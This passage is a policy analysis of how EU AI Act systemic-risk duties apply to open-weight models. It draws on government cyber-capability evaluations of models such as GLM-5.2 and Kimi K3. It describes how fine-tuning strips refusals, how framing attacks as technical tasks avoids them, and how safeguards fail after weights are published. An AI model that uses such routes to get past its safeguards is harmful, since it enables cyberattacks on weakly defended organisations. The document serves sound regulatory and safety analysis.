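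Filtering training data seems to work best when a developer can remove a whole scientific field. It works poorly against tendencies such as rudeness or willingness to help with crime, which a model can learn from almost any part of the data. Hacking, the area where open models have advanced most worryingly in 2026, is especially difficult to filter because attackers and defenders need much the same knowledge. A model trained without material on software flaws cannot help to repair them.

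### How far open models are behind

The UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) have both measured how far open-weight models trail the frontier by testing GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai released in June 2026. UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* covers 70 short hacking tasks and several simulated networks, while CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) also covers general ability. Digital Watch's *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation* summarises an earlier CAISI test, and Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists the research group's own measurements.

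| Open model | What was measured | Evaluator | Months behind closed models |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | General ability | CAISI | About 8 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | Short hacking tasks | UK AISI | 5 |
| GLM-5.2 | General ability | CAISI | About 6 |
| GLM-5.2 | Hacking, several tests combined | CAISI | About 4 |
| GLM-5.2 | Short hacking tasks | UK AISI | 4 |
| GLM-5.2 | Attacks on simulated networks | UK AISI | Almost 7 |
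| Best open models since January 2026 | General ability | Epoch AI | 4 |
| GLM-5.3 | Hacking, several tests combined | Epoch AI | 6–7 |

Epoch AI's most recent estimates put the gap at four months for general ability (May 2026) and six to seven months for hacking (October 2026). It is hard to say whether the gap is closing. UK AISI measured a gap in hacking of six to ten months through most of 2025 and four to seven months in mid-2026, but Epoch AI's estimate for general ability rose from three months in October 2025 to four in May 2026.

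Part of the disagreement comes from the choice of tests. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, found a gap of eight to ten months on tests with private questions and four to six months on tests with public ones. Developers can train on public questions, deliberately or by accident, so those scores may overstate a model's ability. Z.ai, for example, placed GLM-5.2's coding ability between that of two Anthropic models, Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8, but GLM-5.2 did significantly worse than the older Opus 4.6 on a private CAISI test of software engineering.

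A gap measured in months can also hide a large difference in what models can do. In July 2026 the two institutes tested Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 shortly before its weights were due for release. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) includes results from ExploitBench, which gives a model 41 known flaws in part of the Chrome browser and measures how serious an attack it can build from each. The most serious kind lets the attacker run any code on the victim's machine. Kimi K3 built such an attack from none of the flaws, while the best closed models did so from 20 on average.

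K3 did better against a simulated company network that would take a human expert about 20 hours to break into. It got through 17 of the 32 steps on average, compared with 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the best American models. It completed the whole attack in one attempt out of ten. The network had no active defenders, and the designers had left a way in, so this does not mean that K3 could break into a well-run bank. UK AISI and CAISI conclude that it can attack small, weakly defended company networks on its own once someone gives it a foothold.

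The closed models in these comparisons ran without their outer safeguards so that the testers could measure their full ability, but ordinary customers get a more restricted version. The open models' safeguards made little difference to the testers. GLM-5.2 refused most openly malicious requests, but neither it nor K3 ever refused to build an attack when asked to do so as a technical task. CAISI treats such results as a lower bound on misuse because it tested only prompts, and people who host a model themselves can remove its refusals.

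Z.ai's next model, GLM-5.3, came in August. Baptista and Chen reported for Reuters that Z.ai gave it a score of 84.5% for finding and confirming software flaws, compared with 83.8% for Anthropic's Mythos 5. On ExploitBench, Z.ai reported 54.4% for GLM-5.3 and 78.0% for Mythos 5. By these figures, the open model was about as good as Mythos 5 at finding flaws but much worse at exploiting them.

The House committees argue that it is no longer safe to assume a six-month lag in hacking. They cite an American developer's finding that Z.ai's latest model could build complete attacks about as well as Mythos Preview, a closed model released five months earlier. Epoch AI later measured a gap of six to seven months using more than one test, so its figure is better evidence of the typical gap. The committees also want Washington to support American alternatives to Chinese models, which gives them a reason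 to stress the threat. But an attacker needs only one useful ability, and the gap in that ability may be shorter than the average.

### What a gap of some months means for the law

Suppose a closed model first learns to break into weakly defended networks in April, and an open model learns to do the same in October. Between those dates, a criminal who wants to use this ability has to get past a provider's safeguards. After October, the criminal can download the open model instead. The hazard rises in both months, but a rule based only on what models can do would account only for the April increase.

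The Act's standard for high-impact capabilities rises as the most advanced models improve, which could add to this problem. By October, the provider of an open model trained with less than 10^25 FLOP can argue that its model does not match the best closed ones, just as the ability first becomes available without enforceable safeguards.

However, the delay gives defenders what UK AISI calls preparation time, during which organisations with access to the best closed models can find and fix their own weaknesses. Regulators can also use closed models to estimate what open models will be able to do in half a year, and decide in advance which abilities would need special care.

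Six months is a short time to fix everything. In October 2026 Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3 had turned published security fixes for six releases of the Firefox browser into working attacks before users received the updates, at a cost of about $1,000 per release. A published fix shows attackers where the flaw was, so defenders have to shorten the time between publishing a fix and installing it, which many hospitals and town councils will find difficult.

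### The marginal-risk argument

OpenAI used marginal-risk reasoning when it asked whether gpt-oss would advance the open frontier. Kapoor and colleagues, who first set out this approach for open models in 2024, argue for judging a release by the danger it adds beyond what people can already do with closed models, older software or a web search. An open model that repeats what an encyclopedia says about a virus adds no danger, even if its answer looks alarming.

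"On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models" sets out six steps for assessing the misuse risk of an open release. An assessor first describes the threat, including who the attackers are and what resources they have, then establishes how serious the threat already is and how well existing defences work. Only then can the assessor look for evidence of added risk, ask how easily society could defend against it, and state what remains uncertain. Of the seven earlier misuse studies the paper reviews, six are incomplete by this standard.

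They also worked through two cases themselves. For software that finds security flaws, they judged the added risk of open models to be low, since attackers had used automated tools for decades and defenders could use the new ones too. For sexual images of real people made without consent, they judged the added risk to be considerable. People could fine-tune open image models to depict a particular person and run many of these models on a laptop or phone, and there were already victims.

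It is hard to argue that a single developer should withhold a model that adds no risk beyond that of models already released, since doing so deprives users of the model and protects nobody. If OpenAI had withheld gpt-oss in August 2025, for example, everyone who had downloaded DeepSeek's R1 would still have had it.

Deciding what to compare a release with is harder. Publishing a model's weights adds little risk if a criminal can jailbreak a similar hosted model in an afternoon, but it adds a lot if the hosted model's safeguards work, even though the two models have the same abilities. Kapoor and colleagues warn against assuming that closed models are safe, and the same caution applies to assuming that their safeguards are useless.

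The low estimate for hacking also depended on two assumptions that Kapoor and colleagues made explicitly. They assumed that defenders would keep better access to the best tools, and that better models would not greatly change the balance between attack and defence. They also knew of no case in which criminals had successfully used open models to find flaws automatically. In autumn 2026, attackers broke into several of South Korea's largest banks and other financial institutions. The House committees, relying on public reports, say the attack involved an open-source hacking tool running on a DeepSeek model. This one case does not show how much the model contributed, but the 2024 estimate is no longer a safe guide.

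A more basic difficulty is that small increments can add up to a large one. On ExploitBench, GLM-5.2 scored 24% and Kimi K3 32%, and Z.ai reported 54.4% for GLM-5.3, all within about two months. Z.ai may have run the test differently, so the last increase is only approximate. If a rule let developers publish weights only when a model scored no more than ten points above the best existing open model, Kimi K3 would pass and GLM-5.3 would fail. But if two other companies had released open models scoring 40% and 48% in between, GLM-5.3 would pass too, and the public would have the same model without anyone breaking the rule.

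Each release becomes part of the baseline for the next one, so a series of open releases could reach a high level of danger without any clear jump. Wallace and colleagues saw this problem in their own approach and recommended that developers consider absolute risk as well as the increase over the baseline. A regulator could compare each new model with what was available on a fixed date, or set a ceiling that no open model may exceed without further precautions.

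A ceiling has the opposite weakness, because once one company has published a model above it, holding back others does little to stop people who already have the first. Holding back later models would still matter if they were better, cheaper to run or easier to use. It seems sensible to judge a single release by its marginal risk, and to use absolute risk to decide where a rule for all developers should start to apply. Kapoor and colleagues note that even then, the method does not weigh the benefits of openness against the risks and cannot deal with dangers nobody has thought of.

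### What open weights make possible

Independent safety research depends heavily on open weights. CAISI downloaded GLM-5.2 and ran it on its own servers, so Z.ai could not change the model during the test or see what the testers asked. O'Brien and colleagues published their models and data, so others can check their claims about filtering. Researchers can also repeat an experiment on an open model years later, whereas developers of closed models regularly retire the ones that earlier papers used.

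Some research needs more than open weights. Kapoor and colleagues point out that tracing the source of a model's bias requires the training data, which most open developers keep private. Closed developers can also give outsiders access, as they did when the institutes tested models without their outer safeguards. But the developer chooses whom to admit, and a university group with an unwelcome question may wait a long time to be let in.

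One example supports the argument that open release helps defenders. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't* reports that Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself when OpenAI's models attacked it in July 2026. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, argues that systems which stop one attack can fend off millions more. Papadatos, a critic quoted in the same article, considers this overstated because attackers adapt faster than defenders, and a hospital cannot keep up with a ransomware gang that can change its tactics in a week.

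Both may be right about different defenders. Hugging Face has skilled engineers who could use an open model during an attack, but many hospitals do not. Restricting the best models also disadvantages defenders who are not given access. Baptista and Chen report that Anthropic offers Mythos only to vetted organisations, so for a security team outside that group, an open model may be the most capable tool it can use freely.

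Open release also helps competition. Kapoor and colleagues estimated that training Meta's Llama 2 models would have cost about $6 million at 2024 cloud prices, which firms building on the published weights did not have to spend. Open models are also often cheap to run. UK AISI calculated that one long attempt to attack its simulated network cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro. Low prices help start-ups, but they also make it easier for criminals to repeat an attack many times.

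The House committees found that American companies adopt Chinese open models because they are cheap, adaptable and nearly as good as the leading American ones. They warned that these companies could become dependent on the models as developers tighten their licences. But companies can keep using a version they downloaded under a permissive licence. Open models do little to reduce concentration among the chip makers and cloud companies that their users still depend on.

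Open weights let organisations use a model without sending their data to anyone. A hospital can analyse patient records on its own machines, and a bank can search its own code for flaws. eWeek's *Z.ai's GLM-5.2 Tests the Limits of Open-Weight Cybersecurity AI* makes this point about security logs and vulnerability reports, but adds that the organisation then has to manage access, monitoring and testing itself. The largest open models also need expensive servers. A small firm that rents them from a host like Ginkgo still sends its data out, though it can choose the host. Smaller models avoid this problem, and in August 2025 Epoch AI found that models that fit on consumer hardware matched the frontier within a year.

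### Below and above the systemic-risk line

For most models below the line, the evidence gives little reason to treat open release more strictly. Their abilities are usually available elsewhere, often in better hosted models, so publishing the weights adds little danger, and it benefits research, competition and privacy. OpenAI's study supports this for an attacker with a large budget, at least by the standards of 2025.

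Image models and specialised biology models do not fit this picture. Image models can do serious harm without advanced general abilities, and Casper and colleagues report that altered open models have become the most common tools for making synthetic child sexual abuse material. Specialised biology models may be dangerous within one field. For both, the developer's choice of training data matters more than the amount of compute used, and the *Deep Ignorance* experiments suggest that careful filtering can require little extra compute.

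Above the threshold, a developer's loss of control over released weights matters much more. A developer that finds a dangerous ability in a hosted model can add a filter the next day, so it can correct a mistake in its first assessment. With open weights, it has to get the decision right before release and test what a capable attacker could turn the model into. The evidence supports demanding more proof from developers before they publish weights at this level, but not a general ban. The best open models were still well behind the best closed ones at building attacks, and nobody has measured how much of the harm open models cause would have happened anyway.

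A staged release is one practical compromise. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reported that Z.ai would hold back GLM-5.3's weights for two weeks while it tested and strengthened the model's safeguards. According to DeepLearning.AI's *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, Z.ai worked with vetted security partners during that time and then published the weights under the MIT licence. Two weeks is enough to find some faults and repair some software, but it is short compared with a lead of six months. Once the weights were public, Z.ai had no more control over the model than if it had released them at once.

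It is unclear whether GLM-5.3 reaches the compute threshold. If a tenth of its 320 billion parameters were active for each token, as is common in models of this type, the main training run would need about 52 trillion tokens to reach 10^25 FLOP, and Z.ai may have used fewer. Unless other compute brought it over the threshold, the model could then fall outside the presumption of systemic risk, even though it was the most capable at hacking of the open models Epoch AI had tested by October 2026. The case for stricter treatment would then have to be based on its measured abilities.

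## Applying systemic-risk duties to open weights

Suppose Alder finishes a model that clearly belongs in the systemic-risk tier and wants to publish its weights. The open-source exemption does not apply, so Alder must prepare all the ordinary documents and meet the four duties in Article 55: evaluate the model, assess and mitigate its risks, report serious incidents, and protect the model against cyberattacks and theft.

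The article, as reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, does not distinguish between release modes, so Alder would owe the same four duties if it sold access through an API. Any difference has to come from the risk assessment, which must cover the sources of risk as well as the risks. The European Commission's *Recital 110* lists "release and distribution strategies" and "the potential to remove guardrails" among the influences on systemic risk. A model whose risk is acceptable behind an API could therefore pose an unacceptable risk if released for download.

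According to Recital 112 of the EU AI Act, early notification is especially important for models that a provider plans to release as open source, because the necessary compliance measures "may be more difficult to implement" after release. The recital does not tell providers what to do about this. The safety and security chapter of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) is more specific, although only its signatories commit to following it.

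### Evaluating a model that others can retrain

Under Recital 114 of the AI Act, providers should evaluate a model "in particular prior to its first placing on the market" and keep assessing it afterwards. A provider that releases open weights can't correct the copies people already have if later tests reveal problems, so it has to test much more thoroughly before release.

Under the Code, evaluators must be at least as good at drawing out a model's abilities as the people who might misuse it. An API customer can mostly just write prompts, so Alder needs to try jailbreaks. Someone with the weights can also fine-tune the model, so Alder needs to do that too, much as OpenAI did when it built dangerous versions of gpt-oss. The Code sets no budget for this imagined attacker, but for theft it describes a team equivalent to ten experienced professionals who spend several months and up to €1 million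 on one operation. A similar budget would be reasonable here and is close to the $1 million minimum that OpenAI assumed.

Alder must also add a safety margin in case its tests missed some abilities or the model becomes more capable later. The Code normally requires a new report on a provider's most capable models every six months, so for a hosted model the margin mainly has to last until the next report. But people may use a downloaded copy for years, during which better tools and prompts may be developed for it.

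Signatories must normally have independent outside experts evaluate the model as well. Under the Code, at least 20 business days is appropriate for most evaluations. Z.ai held back the weights of GLM-5.3 for half that time.

One of the Code's deadlines works badly for open weights. Alder must normally give the AI Office its risk report on the model by the time it places the model on the market. The office can accept the full report up to 15 business days late if Alder acts in good faith and sends an interim report explaining why it considers the risks acceptable. Alder can still restrict access to a hosted model if the full report is alarming. But if Alder published the weights on the first day, the office might not see the full test results until three weeks after the public could download the model.

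### Safeguards that have to survive publication

The Code requires safeguards that are "sufficiently robust under adversarial pressure", including fine-tuning attacks, and that take account of how the provider releases the model. Several of the safeguards it lists as examples depend on the provider controlling the weights.

| Safeguard in the Code | Does it still work once the weights are public? |
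|---|---|
| Filtering the training data | Often, unless someone trains the missing knowledge back in or supplies it in the prompt |
| Training the model to refuse | Only against people who do not fine-tune the refusals away |
| Filtering and monitoring requests and answers | Only where whoever runs the copy chooses to do it |
| Staging access, for example by withholding the weights at first | No, it works only until publication |
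| Giving others tools to reduce the risk | Yes, if they use them |

Alder's case for publishing will probably fail if it depends on the model refusing dangerous requests. It is much stronger if the model cannot do serious harm even after a capable attacker has retrained it. The risk assessment for open weights is therefore mostly about capabilities, while the assessment for a hosted model can also rely on good safeguards.

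The Code lets each signatory decide what level of capability is too risky to release. Alder must define measurable tiers of risk based on what the model can do, justify them to the AI Office, and release the model only if it judges the risk acceptable. Two developers could set different limits, and a developer that is keen to publish has a reason to set a lenient one. The AI Office can challenge the reasoning, but neither the Act nor the Code gives a figure above which weights are too dangerous to publish.

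A provider does not need outside evaluators if its new model is no riskier than an earlier "safe reference model", meaning that it scores no higher on relevant benchmarks and nothing else about it materially raises the risk. Alder could hardly use its own hosted model as the reference for an open one, even if the two scored the same, because people can remove the open model's safeguards more easily. It might be able to use an earlier open model, which would be a limited form of marginal-risk reasoning.

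Alder might also sell API access first and publish the weights later. The Act probably treats the model as already on the market by then, but the Code requires Alder to update its report when its reasons for accepting the risk no longer hold. Reasons based on filters and account monitoring would stop holding on the day of publication, so Alder would have to reassess the model beforehand.

### Monitoring and incident reports after release

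Signatories must keep gathering information about how a model behaves and what people do with it. Alder can log requests only on its own servers or those of a cooperating host. Other methods in the Code suit open weights better, such as paying people who find faults, supporting academic research, and searching software repositories, forums and known malware for signs of the model. Alder might learn from these methods that people are sharing a version with its refusals removed, but not who is running it on a private server.

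This monitoring may also end too early. Under the Code, it lasts until the provider retires the model from the market. On that wording, Alder could stop monitoring an open model once it deleted the official download, even if people were still using their copies. Article 55 may require more, because it covers risks from a model's use and sets no end date.

The Code's deadlines for a first incident report depend on the harm:

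- two days for serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- five days for a serious cybersecurity breach
- ten days for a death
- 15 days for other serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment

The reporting deadline runs from when the provider becomes aware that its model was involved. If the attacker used a private copy, Alder might learn of its model's part in a break-in months later, or never. It would still meet the deadline if it reported the break-in within five days of finding out. The Code partly compensates for this by requiring signatories to look for incidents in police and media reports, social media, research papers and incident databases, and to make it easier for modifiers and users to report them.

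It is less clear whether Alder must report incidents caused by a copy that someone else has altered. A modifier that used more than a third of the original compute would have its own duties. If a $5 fine-tune removed the model's refusals, only Alder could have a duty to report, so it makes sense to treat the copy as a version of Alder's model. The Code's wording supports this reading because it includes incidents that a model led to only indirectly.

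Alder must also report possible corrective measures. For an open model, these could include a public warning, a corrected version, or a request that hosts such as Ginkgo stop running the faulty one. Under the Code, an incident counts as resolved once the provider has taken measures to repair the harm, where possible, and to reduce the risk. Alder could therefore treat the incident as resolved while copies of the faulty model were still in use.

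### Security up to the day of publication

Publishing a model's weights affects the security duty more than the other systemic-risk duties. Under the Code, signatories must protect the weights only until they publish or securely delete them. Once anyone can download the weights, there is no reason to guard them against theft. Recital 115 of the Act gives this limit some support, since it calls for protection along the entire lifecycle only "if appropriate".

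Alder has to protect a model before publication, even if it intends to give the model away. If a thief takes the weights on Monday and Alder plans to publish them that Friday, Alder has to report a serious incident. The protection still matters because Alder might find a problem on Wednesday and decide not to publish. Versions that Alder never publishes, such as one trained without refusals, should also stay protected.

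Under a second exception, which affects closed models, the security commitment does not apply to a model whose capabilities are inferior to those of at least one model with public weights. One company's open release can therefore end another company's commitment to protect an older closed model. The reasoning is that a thief would gain little from stealing the inferior model. The Code does not specify whether the closed model must be inferior in every respect or only overall. This matters for hacking, where GLM-5.3 matched Mythos 5 in only one respect. Article 55 contains neither exception, so a provider that has not signed the Code would have to find another argument to show that its protection is adequate.

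Open release also creates a security problem, because someone could circulate an altered copy under Alder's name. The Code's security commitment covers theft and unauthorised access or release, but not altered copies. Alder could publish a digital fingerprint of each file so that users can check that they have the original.

### The objection that some duties become impossible

*What Open-Source Developers Need to Know about the EU AI Act's Rules* explains that the open-source exemption lifts in particular requirements that would be "redundant or impractical for openly shared models". Developers can make the same argument about Article 55. Alder cannot filter requests on Ginkgo's servers or switch off a copy in Brazil, and it seems unfair to punish a company for not doing something it cannot do.

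Supporters of the duties can reply that Alder was able to do both before it published the weights, and chose to give up that ability. Article 55 covers risks that stem from placing a model on the market, so Alder has to assess the loss of control too. If the risk is acceptable only while Alder can close abusive accounts, Alder should keep the model on its own servers. Alder can therefore meet the duty, but it has to do so when it decides whether to publish. This reply seems right for safeguards. It is weaker for incident reports, but under the Code providers need only give information for these to the best of their knowledge.

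More seriously, this reasoning could effectively ban open releases of systemic-risk models. No developer can prove that a model will never become dangerous in someone else's hands, so a strict AI Office could find fault with every such release. The Code leaves some room to avoid this by letting providers consider what other models on the market can already do. OpenAI defended the release of gpt-oss partly on this ground.

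Cost is a weaker objection. If training a model costs tens of millions of euros, spending another million on a realistic attack adds at most a tenth to that cost.

### What an order can achieve once copies exist

If the Commission thinks Alder was wrong to publish, it can request measures under Article 93, up to withdrawing or recalling the model, and it can fine a provider that ignores the request. But it can request compliance only with Articles 53 and 54, according to the European Commission's *Article 93*, which reflects the July 2026 amendments.

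The Commission has to show that an evaluation of the model has raised "serious and substantiated concern" of a systemic risk before it can demand better safeguards from a provider with Article 55 duties. Mishcon de Reya's *Article 94* reproduces a recital that lets the AI Office use independent experts for the evaluation and gives providers the procedural rights in the EU's market surveillance regulation. Under that regulation, a company normally has at least ten working days to respond before an authority acts, unless the matter is urgent. At gpt-oss-120b's download rate, people would download a model about 1.4 million more times in that period.

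The Act defines withdrawal and recall only for AI systems. Withdrawing a system means preventing its further supply, while recalling it means getting it back, taking it out of service or disabling it. Alder could do both to a hosted model within hours. Once it has released a model's weights openly, it does not know who has copies, and a standard open-source licence does not oblige anyone to return or delete them.

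A recall order would still have some effect. Many law-abiding companies would stop using the model, and large repositories and cloud companies might remove it, although Article 93 applies only to providers. National authorities could act against known products that contain it, such as Cedar's hiring tool, but a criminal with a copy could keep using it. Recall is therefore more useful against accidental harm, such as bad advice to patients, than against deliberate misuse.

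The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) compares Chinese open models with telecoms equipment from Huawei and ZTE. American carriers kept buying that equipment because it was affordable and worked, and removing it later took years and billions of dollars. Models could be even harder to remove because, while an inspector can find an antenna, the committee reports that much of the American economy's use of Chinese models is hard to track.

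The Commission can achieve more before the weights are public. In *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, Stan (2026) reports that the Commission can evaluate models before release, though the Act does not make providers wait for the result. If Alder already offered its model through an API, it could make a binding commitment not to publish the weights until outside testers had tried to retrain the model for hacking. Such a commitment would reduce misuse more than a recall order issued the day after release.

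### Chinese developers under the Act

Many of the best open models come from China, and European companies are adopting them. According to Huxiu, Siemens has built Alibaba's Qwen models into its software for managing products, and the Estonian company Floxy cut its costs about 92% by moving to DeepSeek-V3. A Chinese developer that places a systemic-risk model on the EU market has the same duties as Alder and also needs a representative in the EU.

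There seems to be no public record of DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot AI or Z.ai notifying the Commission of a systemic-risk model or appointing a representative. This does not show that they have broken the law, because the Act does not require companies to announce either step and it is unclear which of their models exceed 10^25 FLOP. The first list of signatories to the Code, from August 2025, included no Chinese developer, and there is no clear evidence that any has signed since.

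Chinese model developers have also not signed a separate voluntary code on marking AI-generated content. Huxiu counts about 190 signatories and names only one Chinese company, the computer maker Lenovo. It argues that signing would help Chinese developers in Europe but might lead Beijing to restrict the export of their most advanced weights, while not signing makes compliance more expensive. It also suggests that all advanced Chinese models with at least 70 billion parameters are subject to the full systemic-risk duties, but the Act has no such test.

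EU bodies have begun to examine the models themselves. Stanciuc (2026) summarises an October Politico report on this work in *ENISA and the JRC confirm tests of Chinese open-weight AI models*. ENISA, the cybersecurity agency, is testing a couple of Chinese models. The Joint Research Centre, the Commission's science service, is studying the abilities, weaknesses and risks of Chinese models alongside leading American and European ones. It runs the Chinese models on its own secure computers and has not asked their developers for special access.

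These tests do not appear to be an enforcement measure. A Commission official told Politico that safety and security were not the main focus of the research centre's work. The tests also cannot show whether a developer assessed the risks before release or has any way to learn about incidents. The AI Office has to request that information from the developer, and it is unclear whether any of the companies that received its information requests were Chinese.

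The Commission would find it hard to collect a fine from a developer with no office or assets in Europe. It has more leverage over a company like Alibaba, which also sells cloud services there. A developer under pressure could exclude the EU from its next licence, as Meta did for some Llama 4 models. If a firm the size of Cedar still built a product on the model, then on the Commission's reading it could have to meet all the Article 55 duties for a systemic-risk model it had only downloaded.

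### A comparison with genetically modified organisms

EU law on genetically modified organisms has separate rules for keeping an organism contained and for releasing it. Directive 2009/41/EC covers the contained use of modified micro-organisms, for example in a laboratory. The user assesses each activity and assigns it to one of four classes, from negligible to high risk, with stricter containment for higher classes. Work in the lower two classes can generally start once the user has notified the authority, while work in the upper two needs the authority's consent.

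Directive 2001/18/EC covers deliberate release into the environment. It requires a risk assessment and consent beforehand, and its step-by-step principle has developers reduce containment only if the previous step went well. Later amendments let member states restrict the growing of modified crops and updated the risk assessment. Under a deal that EU negotiators reached in December 2025, some gene-edited plants are exempt from most of the release rules. None of these changes merged the two regimes.

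A similar split for AI would put hosted models under graded rules for security and monitoring. Publishing the weights would be a separate legal step with its own assessment and, above some level of capability, would need official consent. Alder might move from selected testers to vetted customers, then to a public API and then to open weights, presenting its results at each step. The Act currently has no separate trigger for releasing the weights and requires no consent for any of these steps.

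The comparison between releasing organisms and releasing model weights fails in several ways. A contained microbe should reach nobody outside the laboratory, but a hosted model may have millions of users who can try to misuse it, so hosting is already a partial release. Unlike organisms, which can reproduce and spread by themselves, weights spread only when people copy them, and the largest models need expensive computers to run. However, few people try to make a released crop more dangerous, while many fine-tune models to remove their safeguards.

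An authority can do a lot to keep a crop out of European fields, but Europeans can download weights published anywhere in the world. If the EU alone required consent, a refusal would stop European developers from publishing the model and law-abiding companies from using it, but it would do little to stop criminals.
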